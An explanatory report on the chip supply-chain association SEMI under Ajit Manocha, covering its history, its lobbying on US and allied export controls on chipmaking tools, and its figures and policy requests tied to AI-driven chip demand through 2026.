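# SEMI under Ajit Manocha: the chip supply-chain association on export controls and AI demand

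## What SEMI is, who leads it and which rules it lobbies on

SEMI is the global trade association for companies that supply and use the machines, materials and software needed to design and make chips. It was founded in 1970, is based in Milpitas, California, and has more than 4,000 companies in its network. Ajit Manocha, a former head of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, has been its president and CEO since March 2017. People in the chip business know SEMI mainly for its SEMICON trade shows, technical standards and sales statistics. It also lobbies governments, and in Washington it regularly lobbies on export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can go to a given country, buyer or use. US controls on chipmaking tools bound for China directly affect what many of its members may sell.

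### How tools reach a fab

A fab, or chip factory, builds chips in layers on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a film, a lithography machine prints a circuit pattern with light, another machine etches away the unwanted material, and inspection systems check for defects. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. Fabs generally buy the machines directly from their makers, whose engineers install them on site and maintain them for years. Other suppliers continually deliver blank wafers, gases and light-sensitive coatings. Makers of design software instead license it to chip designers such as Nvidia, which use it to lay out a chip and then send the finished design to a fab, often one that belongs to TSMC in Taiwan.

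Companies from three countries supply most of the main chipmaking machines. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together are strong in deposition, etching and inspection. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography and is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. China also has its own toolmakers, including NAURA.

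The best AI chips come from fabs that run the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a government can limit who makes such chips by controlling a few kinds of machine, without regulating the chips themselves. Service matters as well as sales, and the US rules of October 2022 also kept Americans from supporting China's advanced fabs, as Freifeld (2023) reported for Reuters in *Dutch, Japanese curbs on chip equipment to China*.

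### From a trade show to a lobby

SEMI grew out of a dispute over exhibition space in the late 1960s. Bill Hugle, who ran an equipment company, wanted the big electronics shows to give semiconductor suppliers their own section, but the organisers would not meet him. According to 3D InCites, he then set up the Semiconductor Equipment and Materials Institute with Fred Kulicke and John Dannelly, two other equipment executives. (The "I" has stood for "International" since 1982.) It started with 55 companies, according to Chip History's *SEMICON Conceived*. SEMI's timeline shows that the first SEMICON show drew 80 exhibitors and 2,800 visitors to a California fairground in 1971, and that wafer suppliers who wanted common diameters started the standards programme in 1973. SEMICON shows followed in Europe, Japan and Korea. SEMICON China, which began in Shanghai in August 1988, still runs.

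Export policy was on SEMI's agenda from the start. Hugle wanted the association to lobby for easier sales behind the Iron Curtain. He told a newspaper in the early 1970s that "Communists are going to get the equipment anyway", so the only question was whose balance of payments would benefit. Trade lawyers call this condition foreign availability, which means that suppliers outside the country imposing a control offer comparable products.

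SEMI runs seven annual expositions and maintains more than 1,000 standards and guidelines, the work of over 5,000 volunteers. It also sells market data, including a monthly report on equipment billings that covers seven regions and 24 market segments, according to SEMI in late 2025. Newspapers mostly report the quarterly headline figure. The latest shows worldwide equipment billings in the third quarter of 2026 up 45% from a year earlier (SEMI, 2026).

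### Members who compete with one another

SEMI claimed nearly 2,000 member companies in early 2017 and over 3,000 in its release on the third quarter of 2025. By May 2026, it said it was "connecting over 4,000 companies" (SEMI, 2026). The increase of about a thousand in roughly half a year is probably due partly to how SEMI counts, since the companies it connects may not all be members. However, SEMI's publicity for its 2026 Southeast Asian show does call them members.

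In a letter accompanying the May 2026 text, SEMI and 23 members asked Congress to extend the 35% tax credit on US chip investment. The signers included the toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and the American arm of Tokyo Electron, as well as their customers Intel, TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Texas Instruments. Suppliers of wafers and materials such as GlobalWafers and Entegris also signed, though they had a grievance because the credit does not cover materials, chemicals or design software. Such a group can easily agree on subsidies, because a tax credit that helps a chipmaker build a fab also brings orders to the toolmakers.

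Export controls divide SEMI's members. When the United States alone forbids a sale, an American toolmaker loses an order that a Japanese or Dutch one may pick up. Freifeld quoted a filing of 31 January 2023 in which SEMI made this complaint on behalf of US equipment companies, some of which had reportedly lost 20% of their share of the Chinese market in recent months. Yet Toshiki Kawai, the head of Japan's Tokyo Electron, had joined SEMI's international board in 2022. SEMI's announcement of that year's election shows that Jinrong Zhao, chairman of the Chinese toolmaker NAURA, was also on the board. Chinese toolmakers have even more to gain when Chinese fabs cannot buy American tools. The board still includes American, Japanese and Chinese executives. Members re-elected Kawai and Tim Archer, the head of Lam, in October 2025, according to SEMI (2025), and SEMI's *Board of Directors* lists Li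 Zheng, chief executive of the Chinese chip packager JCET.

SEMI calls itself "country neutral". John Cooney, then its vice president for advocacy, wrote in *SEMI Focus on Public Policy* that its filing on the October 2022 rules conveyed companies' "observations and opinions" and did not mean that SEMI had given up on free trade. That description understates the filing, in which SEMI also told the US government when it should grant more licences. But the post shows how awkward export controls are for an association whose members include both the companies that lose sales and the customers they would have sold to.

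SEMI also represents small suppliers, such as makers of valves or specialty gases, which often cannot lobby for themselves the way a company the size of Applied Materials can. When the White House put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers in September 2025, SEMI's staff began collecting evidence from members with "particular attention to smaller companies", according to *Washington DC*, the blog of SEMI's lobbyists there.

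Outsiders often confuse SEMI with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for US chip companies. SIA (2024) describes its members as companies that research, design and manufacture semiconductors, and they account for 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. Nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms are also members, according to SIA (2026). Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, chairs SIA's board in 2026. The two associations overlap in membership and often want the same things, but a ban on tool sales to China directly reduces the revenue of SEMI's toolmakers, while it may hold back a US chipmaker's Chinese competitor. They also file separately. SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2023), on the October 2022 controls, is dated 13 January 2023, two and a half weeks before SEMI's comments.

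### Ajit Manocha and the people before him

Manocha came to SEMI from the customers' side of the chip supply chain. He studied at the University of Delhi and took a master's degree in physical chemistry at Kansas State University, then joined AT&T Bell Laboratories as a research scientist and worked on dry etching, one of the basic steps in making chips. He went on to run manufacturing for Philips Semiconductors (now NXP) and worldwide operations for the memory maker Spansion. In June 2011 he became interim CEO of GlobalFoundries, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and the board made the appointment permanent that October, according to GlobalFoundries (2011). While there, he also chaired the industry association SIA. Sanjay Jha replaced him in January 2014, and Manocha went back to advising the company's shareholder, as GlobalFoundries (2014) announced.

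SEMI (2017) announced Ajit Manocha's appointment on 21 February 2017, and he started on 1 March. Earlier leaders included Bill Reed, who became president in 1983, and Stanley Myers, who had run the wafer maker Siltec. Myers led SEMI from 1996 to 2011, according to Addison's *SEMI Oral History Interview*. Denny McGuirk followed on 14 November 2011, according to Laser Focus World's *SEMI has a new CEO* (2011). McGuirk announced his retirement in October 2016 and stayed until Manocha arrived, as SEMI had said he would in *McGuirk remaining to pass baton to successor* (2016).

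Under Manocha, SEMI expanded beyond chipmaking in 2019, when a restructuring opened it to the wider electronics supply chain, according to its biography of him. SEMI's *Meet Ajit* also lists a second board to bring in companies from that chain, programmes on training and climate, and direct work with chip users in fields such as medical technology and data centres. During the Covid-19 pandemic, SEMI's lobbyists pressed governments to class chip production as essential business, then turned to subsidies and export controls. This is SEMI's own account, and it credits Manocha with changes that were partly due to Washington, which began to subsidise and restrict the chip industry on a new scale in these years. Any head of SEMI would have needed more lobbyists. Manocha was still in the post in October 2026, when Liu (2026) interviewed him at SEMICON West for *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry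 by 2035*, and SEMI had not announced a successor.

### How SEMI makes and delivers a position

The staff of SEMI's Washington office, a team of six, explained their methods in June 2026 at a webinar for the ESD Alliance (2026), the SEMI group for makers of chip design software. One slide made the case for taking part with the line "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu." On export controls, the staff work mainly through the Trade and Export Control Committee, a standing forum of member companies that meets every month, and more often when something happens. Members debate and agree on a common position, which the staff then present to government in written comments on proposed rules, letters to officials and congressional leaders, and meetings. A weekly newsletter tells members what the agencies have done.

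In December 2025 SEMI filed a response to the Commerce Department, which had asked how it should run a new programme to promote American AI exports. SEMI's staff first talked to the officials in charge, then drafted the response with member companies. It recommended, among other things, that the department include chipmaking technology and older types of chip in the "AI stack" it would promote abroad, which would open the programme to many more of SEMI's members. The department also restricts those members' exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the controls.

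The most visible event of the year is the Washington fly-in. From 3 to 5 March 2026, 85 people from member companies met with 120 congressional offices, according to the ESD Alliance slides, and with officials from BIS, the White House science office and the US Trade Representative. SEMI's *Washington Fly-In* (2026) gives rounder numbers and lists more topics: tariffs, tax, research money, the CHIPS Act subsidies, workforce and environmental rules. It lists export controls and tariffs together, under a request for "narrowly tailored, coordinated" rules. The visitors also gave an award to Senator Todd Young of Indiana. Manocha holds such meetings himself; in the spring of 2025 he met administration officials and members of Congress about tariffs.

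### The rules and their vocabulary

The Export Administration Regulations contain the US export controls on commercial technology. Some are countrywide controls, which cover every buyer in a country. Others apply to named companies, especially those on a blacklist called the Entity List, or to particular uses. For example, an ordinary tool may need a licence if the seller knows it will help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. For some design software and other items, the licence requirement also applies when the seller does not know whether the fab makes advanced chips.

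Export controls also differ in how many governments take part. A control is unilateral when one country imposes it and the other supplier countries have no equivalent rules, plurilateral when a smaller group of suppliers acts together, and multilateral when all or most supplier countries take part. The usual forum for multilateral controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses.

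The regulations cover everything in the United States and every US-made item anywhere in the world. Two further rules extend them to some foreign-made goods. Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to a foreign-made product if its share of controlled American content exceeds a set threshold, generally 25%, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. The Foreign Direct Product Rule covers certain foreign-made goods, even if they contain no American parts, when they are the direct product of controlled US technology or software, or are made by a plant or equipment that is itself such a product.

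BIS has used these instruments more and more widely since 2020:

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| May and August 2020 | Extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips that foreign fabs make for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company |
| October 2022 | Restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools; limited the help Americans may give to certain Chinese fabs |
| October 2023 | Covered more chips, required licences for more countries, and cut the de minimis threshold to 0% for certain lithography machines |
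| March 2024 | Corrected and clarified the earlier rules |
| September 2024 | Added controls on advanced tools and quantum technology in a plurilateral framework with allies, outside Wassenaar |
| December 2024 | Greatly expanded controls on tools, software and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in AI chips; added new de minimis and Foreign Direct Product rules |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide |

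The entries from October 2022 onwards follow the ESD Alliance slides, which two lawyers from the firm Covington presented. In May 2025 the Trump administration told BIS not to enforce the last entry, the AI Diffusion Rule, but as of June 2026 nobody had formally repealed it. SEMI objected from the beginning of the series, warning in SEMI (2020) that the August 2020 rules would harm the US chip industry and with it national security. Among US allies, the Dutch government announced limits on sales of advanced DUV machines to China in early 2023 (Jin, *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*), and Japan was preparing its own limits.

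A hypothetical sale shows how the two rules for foreign goods work. A company outside the United States sells a lithography machine to an advanced Chinese fab for $50 million, and the machine contains $5 million of controlled American components. The American share is 10%, below the general threshold of 25%, so the de minimis rule does not bring the sale under US rules. With $15 million of such components, the share would be 30% and the seller would have to follow US rules. If the machine is one of those for which BIS set the threshold at 0% in October 2023, the seller would have to follow them even if it contained only one controlled American part.

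If the company then redesigns the machine without American parts, the de minimis calculation no longer applies. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can still apply if the company used controlled US software to develop the machine or American equipment to build it, and the rule names the buyer or destination. BIS has written exceptions into both rules for countries with their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so many sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on Dutch and Japanese licences rather than American ones. The MATCH Act, an April 2026 bill, would extend US rules to companies in allied countries that do not match American controls.

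## SEMI's case for narrow export controls agreed with allies

Since at least 2020, SEMI has told the US government that it accepts export controls for national security but wants them to be narrow, matched by other supplier countries and written with advice from industry. SEMI argues that companies outside the United States make tools comparable to most American ones, so when Washington alone forbids a sale, the Chinese buyer gets its tool from a foreign rival. American toolmakers fund research from worldwide sales, so lost orders leave them less to spend on the next generation of tools. Buyers who fear further rules also start to avoid American tools and parts that they could still legally buy.

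Suppose a Chinese fab wants $100 million of etching machines, which it could buy from either an American or a Japanese company. If only the United States forbids the sale, the Japanese company gets the order and the fab opens on time. If the American company normally spends 15% of its revenue on research, it then has $15 million less for research, while its rival has more. If Japan forbids the sale too, neither company gains an advantage over the other, and the fab has to do without the machines or buy Chinese ones. But this argument depends on the quality of the alternatives. If the Japanese machines were much worse, a US ban would slow the fab even without Japan's help.

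SEMI was making parts of this case before the United States tightened its rules on Huawei. After holding two trade seminars in the autumn of 2018, its staff wrote in a post collected in SEMI's *export controls* that some companies operating in China, where the seminars took place, had cancelled American orders and switched to suppliers outside the reach of US measures. The staff did not name the companies or give the value of the cancelled orders. The companies may have been avoiding tariffs as much as export controls, since the United States had by then imposed or threatened tariffs on all Chinese imports.

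### The Huawei letter and the $21 billion

In early 2020 the Commerce Department was preparing two rules against Huawei. One would have required foreign fabs to get a licence before using American tools to make chips for Huawei. The other would have extended the de minimis rule to foreign-made chips with very little American content. On 18 February President Trump objected on Twitter that the United States must not become a difficult country to buy from, and complained of "the always used National Security excuse".

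Manocha thanked him in a letter in the first week of March, according to SEMI (2020). He warned that the proposals could unsettle the industry's suppliers, make companies less willing to expand and bring about "the design-out of U.S. technology and U.S. components". Design-out means customers change their products or production lines so they no longer need American parts or machines.

Joe Pasetti, who ran SEMI's public policy work, described the letter in a post and put a figure on what was at stake. The forecast for 2020 sales of chipmaking tools outside the United States was about $53 billion, and American companies had roughly 40% of the market:

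$53 billion × 0.40 = $21.2 billion

Pasetti left out the American market because the proposals directly affected only fabs abroad. He wrote that over $21 billion in sales "could be affected". The sum covers everything American toolmakers expected to sell to foreign fabs in a year, including fabs that made nothing for Huawei and would have needed no licence. A fab that did supply Huawei could apply for a licence, give up the customer, or take American machines off the lines that served it. Toolmakers would have lost sales mainly in the last case.

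A forecast of losses would therefore also need to estimate how much of the $21 billion came from fabs that supplied Huawei, and how much of their spending those fabs would have moved to other toolmakers. If, for illustration, the first share were a quarter and the second a tenth, the loss would be about $530 million a year. Pasetti gave neither share, but he did point out that the proposals could also have harmed foreign toolmakers whose machines contain American parts, which this calculation leaves out.

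The president's objection did not last. BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei's chip suppliers in May 2020 and widened it again in August.

### The $17 million already lost

SEMI filed comments on the May rule on 14 July, 60 days after BIS issued it. It reported that American suppliers had already lost $17 million in sales to firms unrelated to Huawei. The figure, which SEMI repeated in its statement of 24 August, excludes lost sales to Huawei itself. SEMI used it as evidence of design-out, because customers whom the rule did not target were apparently turning away from American tools and design software.

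The $17 million was what companies said they had lost in two months under a rule that SEMI itself called relatively narrow, while the $21 billion was a year's sales that a proposed rule might affect. At the same pace, a full year's losses would come to only about $100 million, or half a percent of the $21 billion. Fabs plan their tool purchases long in advance, so most of any switch to other suppliers would show up later. But SEMI's statement gave no breakdown by company or customer, and a supplier that loses an order has reason to blame the government. The $17 million shows at most that some customers reacted quickly, and is far too small to show that American toolmakers were losing their foreign market in the summer of 2020.

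SEMI expected the August rule to do more damage. In the statement, it argued that worldwide sales pay for much of American research on chip technology, so lower sales would reduce research and eventually weaken national security. SEMI did not estimate the size of this effect. Research budgets depend on a company's total sales, so a toolmaker that loses Chinese orders may not have to cut research if demand elsewhere is booming.

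In the statement, SEMI also asked for 120 days for companies to finish and ship items already in production on 17 August. It requested timely licence decisions and flexibility on sales unrelated to 5G mobile networks, the part of Huawei's business that most worried Washington.

### Who else sells the tools

Later in 2020, SEMI had to say which chip technology the United States should control at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required BIS to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security and to control their export to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The act defined neither "foundational" nor "essential". BIS asked for advice on foundational technologies in August, and a broad definition could have covered ordinary chipmaking tools.

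In its comments of 9 November, SEMI argued that most chip technology, especially tools and materials, should stay off the list. It said most of this technology was not essential to national security, and that existing multilateral controls generally covered the exceptions. It also cited the Act, which requires BIS to consider whether a technology is already available abroad and whether a control would harm its development in the United States.

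The comments also show that SEMI wanted narrow controls that restrict only the buyer or use officials are worried about, not the technology itself. For example, BIS could require a licence to sell an etching machine to a fab with military customers, but let a fab that makes chips for washing machines buy the same model without one. This approach allows more sales than a ban on the machine, but officials have to know what each fab makes and whether it is telling the truth.

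SEMI wanted BIS to delay a control until the relevant multilateral body had agreed to it, and not to impose one that the body was unlikely to adopt. Under this approach, a single government could have blocked any new American control on chipmaking tools, because the main such body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia.

Two and a half months later, on 25 January 2021, Manocha proposed a more workable forum in a letter to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's nominee for Commerce Secretary. Reuters obtained the letter and reported on it in *Chip industry group urges Biden admin to review export controls on China* (Freifeld, 2021). Manocha wrote that US-only controls on items with foreign equivalents were "generally ineffective in supporting national security goals". Because a handful of countries export most of the key chip technology, he suggested a plurilateral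 regime among them, and SEMI enclosed a list of issues that the negotiators would have to settle. According to Freifeld, SEMI thought Washington could work with the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea.

In an appendix, SEMI charted the foreign availability of the major types of chipmaking tools and materials and found competitive alternatives from non-American suppliers for nearly all of them. This is the most direct support SEMI has offered for its starting point, though it comes from the companies' own association. A chart by type of tool can show that a rival exists, but it takes much more detail to show that the rival's machines work as well in the most advanced fabs, or that it could make enough of them to replace the American ones.

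The rival supplier's location also matters. If a Chinese fab can replace an American machine only with a Japanese one, an agreement with Japan would block the replacement, so foreign availability becomes a reason to negotiate. But no agreement among allies will keep the fab from buying an equally good machine from a Chinese company. The partner countries SEMI proposed in 2021 suggest that it was thinking mainly of competitors in allied countries.

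Manocha reported that foreign competitors were already advertising their goods as "free from U.S. export controls". According to eeNews Europe, he also warned Raimondo of two risks that have little to do with market share: China might retaliate against American exporters and their customers, and the US government would know less about what the world's products can do, and what their makers plan next, as those products came to contain fewer American parts. The second is one of the letter's better arguments, because it gives the government its own reason to want American companies in foreign fabs. But it would apply to almost any sale, including some that the government has good reason to stop.

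Much of the letter was about procedure. The Trump administration had not asked industry for comments before restricting sales to more than 100 organisations that it linked to the Chinese military. Its August 2020 rule on Huawei had unintentionally covered some foreign-made production and test equipment, and Manocha asked Raimondo to correct it quickly. He also wanted a formal inquiry in which companies could comment on the recent rules, and a smaller backlog of licence applications. In his view, a delayed licence was in effect a refusal. A fab that needs a machine by a certain month will order it from another supplier if the licence is late, even if BIS would eventually have granted it.

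### Stricter allies or more licences

The October 2022 rules tested SEMI's demand for allied controls. They effectively cut China's advanced fabs off from all American technology and support, which went well beyond restricting a list of tools. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to impose curbs of their own. SEMI welcomed the agreement in its filing of 31 January but expected the allied rules to be much weaker than the American ones, as Freifeld (2023) reported.

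SEMI argued that if Japan and the Netherlands restricted only certain machines, an advanced Chinese fab could still buy other machines from them and hire Japanese or Dutch engineers to keep its lines running. It called such restrictions "largely ineffective" unless the allies also adopted broader controls on advanced Chinese fabs and stopped their people from supporting them. If the allies would not go that far, SEMI wanted the United States to license more sales to Chinese customers without military ties, after considering whether comparable products were available from other countries.

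One of the two options would cut China's advanced fabs off from nearly all outside help, and the other would let in more American tools. Either would narrow the gap between American toolmakers and their foreign rivals. The filing suggests that SEMI cared more about equal treatment than about how strict the rules were. But strict rules for everyone would have cost its Japanese and Dutch members sales they could still make.

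SEMI also wrote that advanced production in China could continue with "Chinese-made equipment", among other things. Matching controls in Japan and the Netherlands would not restrict that supply and might bring Chinese toolmakers more orders. This makes the case for allied controls weaker than it looked in the 2021 letter, though how much weaker depends on how good the Chinese machines are.

As evidence of harm, SEMI reported that American toolmakers had been losing market share in China for two years before the filing, as Chinese companies prepared for new curbs, and that the losses had sped up since October. It expected US-only controls to divert billions of dollars in sales to foreign competitors. Some companies reportedly suffered a 20% fall in share, which is a much stronger sign of trouble than the $17 million of 2020, but that figure describes hard-hit companies, not the industry average.

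When BIS tightened the rules again in October 2023, SEMI (2023) responded in two sentences. It recognised that a strong American chip sector was central to the government's security aims, mentioned "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep evaluating the consequences. The tone was milder than in August 2020, when SEMI predicted that new rules would ultimately undermine national security. This may be partly because the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own limits by October 2023, which made it harder to call the American policy unilateral. SEMI's members also disagreed about what should come next, and a short statement was easier to agree on.

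### What SEMI says to other governments

On 4 March 2024, SEMI published a paper by its European branch, SEMI Europe, addressed to the European Union (SEMI, 2024). The European Commission had just proposed several economic security measures, including ideas for handling export controls jointly. SEMI Europe (2024) called export controls "a last resort for cases with genuine concerns for national security" and asked the EU to keep its own rules focused on clearly identified risks.

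SEMI Europe worried most that EU member states would each add their own controls. As with US-only controls, if one member state restricts a machine and its neighbour does not, companies in the first lose business to companies in the second, and the machine is still exported from the EU. SEMI Europe therefore wanted member states to align their controls more closely. It also wrote that recent geopolitical developments meant Wassenaar could no longer produce agreed rules, and that governments needed another forum.

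The Commission was considering whether governments should review European companies' investments abroad. SEMI Europe opposed this more firmly, as major interference in business decisions, and argued that better-coordinated export controls should be the main way to stop sensitive technology from leaking. SEMI wants export controls only as a last resort, but its European branch recommended them here because it seemed to consider investment reviews worse.

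According to the paper, better coordination would also help the EU confront other countries' unilateral export controls and manage pressure on individual member states. SEMI Europe did not say which countries it meant, but the Netherlands, where ASML is based, had recently agreed to restrict exports to China along American lines. SEMI had urged the US government to get allies to adopt broader controls, yet it was asking the EU for help against this kind of pressure. Both requests reflect what its members in each place want. Common rules that the allies negotiated freely would satisfy both groups, but if the allies refuse to go as far as the US does, SEMI cannot fully support both its American and its European members.

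SEMI has also responded to export controls that had little or nothing to do with Washington's. In July 2019 Japan announced that it would require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking, and drop the country from its list of trusted partners. SEMI consulted its board and set up a team of member companies and its regional presidents in both countries. Manocha then told the two governments how an escalation could harm them and encouraged them to "resolve their differences", but did not say which side was right. When China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, in July 2023, SEMI Europe prepared comments for the EU institutions (SEMI Europe, 2024).

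### The requests of 2026

By the mid-2020s, SEMI was focusing less on whether the United States should control chipmaking tools and more on how it runs the system. In its December 2025 response on the government's programme to promote AI exports, SEMI asked for faster licensing, with scrutiny proportionate to the risk of misuse or diversion. It also wanted vetted foreign companies to be allowed to take part, and listed BIS among the agencies that could help speed up exports, according to a post in SEMI's *Public Policy*.

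SEMI's US Policy Strategy of January 2026 contains five requests on export controls:

- a narrower Foreign Direct Product Rule
- faster licence decisions
- periodic review of whether controls work
- more money for BIS
- the return of the advisory committees through which industry experts counsel the agency

Most of these requests go back to the complaints of 2020 and 2021. The Huawei letter was about the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and a narrower version of the rule would let more foreign companies use American tools and software without bringing their own sales under US rules. Manocha had complained to Raimondo about slow licences and asked for a review of recent policy. A regular review is a bigger request, since BIS would have to keep checking whether a control had denied Chinese fabs the tools or had only changed who sold them. This is reasonable to ask of any export control, but a review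 could also weaken SEMI's case for lifting a US-only control if it found that the control had slowed China's fabs.

The bigger budget that the industry wants for its regulator, BIS, could help SEMI's members, because BIS needs staff to process licences and a company may lose an order with each month of delay. The money could also pay for investigators, which would mean stricter enforcement against those members. The committees would give BIS technical knowledge that it may lack, such as whether a foreign machine matches an American one. But committee members would often work for companies that want to sell the American machine, so BIS would also need other sources.

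SEMI's basic request has changed little. In March 2020 it wanted controls "narrowly tailored to specific national security concerns" and applied multilaterally with major trading partners. It asked the Commerce Department for "narrowly tailored and multilateral" policies in April 2021, and Congress for "narrowly tailored, coordinated" controls in March 2026. The change from "multilateral" to "coordinated" makes sense if Wassenaar no longer works, since a few supplier countries can coordinate without it. But "coordinated" doesn't specify how the allies come to agree. They might decide for themselves that the risk justifies a control, or give in to the kind of American pressure the MATCH Act would apply.

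## What SEMI says about AI demand and asks of governments

SEMI reports that spending on chipmaking tools set a record in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and it attributes this mainly to AI. It cites the same boom when it asks governments for tax credits, lighter tariffs and help with exports. In July 2026 it also asked the White House not to interfere with the price of memory chips, which AI demand had made scarce.

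### A trillion dollars, four years early

SEMI used to expect worldwide chip sales to reach $1 trillion a year in 2030. It later changed its forecast to 2027 and then, in February 2026, to that year. Joe Stockunas, who runs SEMI in North America, proposed a toast to the milestone when SEMICON West opened in San Francisco on 13 October. He said sales had grown almost fourfold from $400 billion in 2019, according to *SEMI “반도체 1조달러 돌파, 2035년 3조달러 간다* (이, 2026).

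A separate count by SIA, the chip companies' association, supports the 2026 date. 박 (2026) reported in *세계 반도체 매출, 1조 달러 넘어섰다…18개월 연속 성장* that sales passed $1 trillion in the first eight months and that SIA expects over $1.6 trillion for the year. Chen (2026) reported in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* that third-quarter sales were $517.7 billion, 24.1% more than in the second quarter. SIA is a lobby too, but on this evidence SEMI's forecasts were too low, and an association talking up its industry would be expected to forecast too high.

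Sales figures also rise when chip prices do. Memory prices climbed steeply in the year to July 2026, so part of the early trillion in sales came from higher prices rather than more chips.

SEMI forecasts that AI's share of chip revenue will rise from 35% in 2025 to 54% in 2030. Revenue from other chips could still grow. If total revenue doubled over those five years, for example, AI revenue would roughly triple and the rest would grow by about 40%.

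Reports differ on the outlook for 2035 that Manocha gave at the same show. According to the headlines of Liu's interview and 이's article, he expects a $3 trillion industry, but in Liu's opening sentence he calls $2 trillion "entirely achievable". The lower figure would be odd, because the industry already sells about $2.1 trillion of chips a year at its third-quarter pace. From SIA's $1.6 trillion for 2026, sales would need to grow by only 2.5% a year to reach $2 trillion in 2035, and by about 7% a year to reach $3 trillion. Manocha therefore probably forecast $3 trillion, though he may have mentioned $2 trillion as a safe minimum.

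### What the equipment figures count

Worldwide billings for chipmaking equipment, the amounts that toolmakers invoice their customers, reached $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 45% more than a year earlier and 21% more than in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). SEMI compiles billings from data that its members and the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan submit, and sorts them by the customer's region, so a Dutch lithography machine for a fab in South Korea counts toward South Korea's total.

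Billings reflect what fabs decided to buy some time ago. The Chinese toolmaker Piotech usually delivers a machine three to six months after the customer signs, and fabs generally test a new machine for another three to 24 months before accepting it (张, 2026, *半导体设备企业三季报*). If AI companies cut their orders, toolmakers could still report high billings for several quarters. The record of late 2026 is good evidence that fabs were expanding, but weak evidence about whether AI demand will last.

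The regional figures for the second quarter, from 박 (2026), in *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*, show where the growth came from:

| Region | Billings, Q2 2026 | Change from Q2 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | $11.91 billion | +5% |
| Taiwan | $10.89 billion | +24% |
| South Korea | $9.08 billion | +54% |
| North America | $3.50 billion | +27% |
| Japan | $2.44 billion | −9% |
| Europe | $1.23 billion | +70% |
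| World, including other regions | $40.53 billion | +23% |

South Korea and Taiwan account for about 70% of the increase and China for about 7%. South Korea's growth came largely from Samsung and SK hynix, which were adding capacity for AI memory. China was still the largest market, with 29% of the total. Its share had been about 43% in the third quarter of 2025, when, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor equipment billings increased 11 yoy in 3q25* (2025), Chinese fabs bought $14.56 billion of equipment. Chinese spending varies a lot from quarter to quarter, but it was flat over 2025 as a whole, at $49.3 billion, according to SEMI. So China's share has shrunk mainly because other regions are buying more. SEMI expects China to remain the largest market through 2028.

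SEMI lobbies with these numbers, but toolmakers' published accounts provide a check on them. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.66 billion, 55.2% more than a year earlier (박, 2026, *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장*). Applied Materials reported 25% growth for the quarter that ended in late July (황, 2026, *어플라이드 머티어리얼즈, 3분기 매출 91.2억달러 '역대 최대'*). SEMI's growth figures for the closest quarters are 45% and 23%. Two companies' sales can't confirm a world total, and they include services as well as new machines, but they make it unlikely that SEMI is exaggerating the boom. Chinese toolmakers' accounts also fit the slower growth in China. NAURA's revenue, for example, rose by only 1.3% in the third quarter (张).

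SEMI's equipment forecasts look cautious too. In July it predicted sales of $165.9 billion for 2026. Billings for the first three quarters total about $126 billion, which leaves about $40 billion for the fourth. If the forecast and the billings cover the same equipment, fourth-quarter billings would have to fall 18% from the third quarter for the forecast to hold.

### Tax credits, tariffs and export promotion

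SEMI's main request to Congress is to widen and extend the Section 48D tax credit, which lets a company subtract from its US taxes 35% of what it invests in a US factory that makes chips or chipmaking tools. A company that puts $10 billion of qualifying investment into a chip factory gets $3.5 billion. A supplier that builds a $200 million plant to make chemicals for that factory gets nothing, but would get $70 million under SEMI's proposal. As the law stood in May 2026, the credit covered only projects on which construction began by the end of that year.

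SEMI made the suppliers' case at a House Semiconductor Caucus event on 17 March 2026. Executives from four materials companies, Entegris, Materion, Avient and CoorsTek, told congressional staff how a disruption in the supply of critical materials could threaten the whole manufacturing process. This is a good reason to help materials companies, but the Commerce Department already offers them grants under an amended programme for makers of materials and tools. It considers projects below $20 million unlikely to be large enough for these grants, so SEMI's smallest members may have more to gain from a wider tax credit.

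Royal Kastens, SEMI's vice president for public policy, wrote about demand in a post on the 2025 tax law, which permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. Kastens said that AI and quantum technology were driving up demand for chips and that "meeting this demand requires billions in capital investment". That is true, but strong demand also gives companies a reason to invest without a subsidy. It doesn't mean they will build in the United States. SEMI expects work to start on 20 fabs and production lines worldwide in 2026, only three of them in the United States (박, 2026, *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*). The forecast covers fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size for most advanced chips. It has equipment spending in the Americas rising from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, or from 12% to 18% of the world total. A tax credit may be worth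 its cost if the US government wants a bigger share for security reasons, which are a stronger argument for the credit than the AI boom alone.

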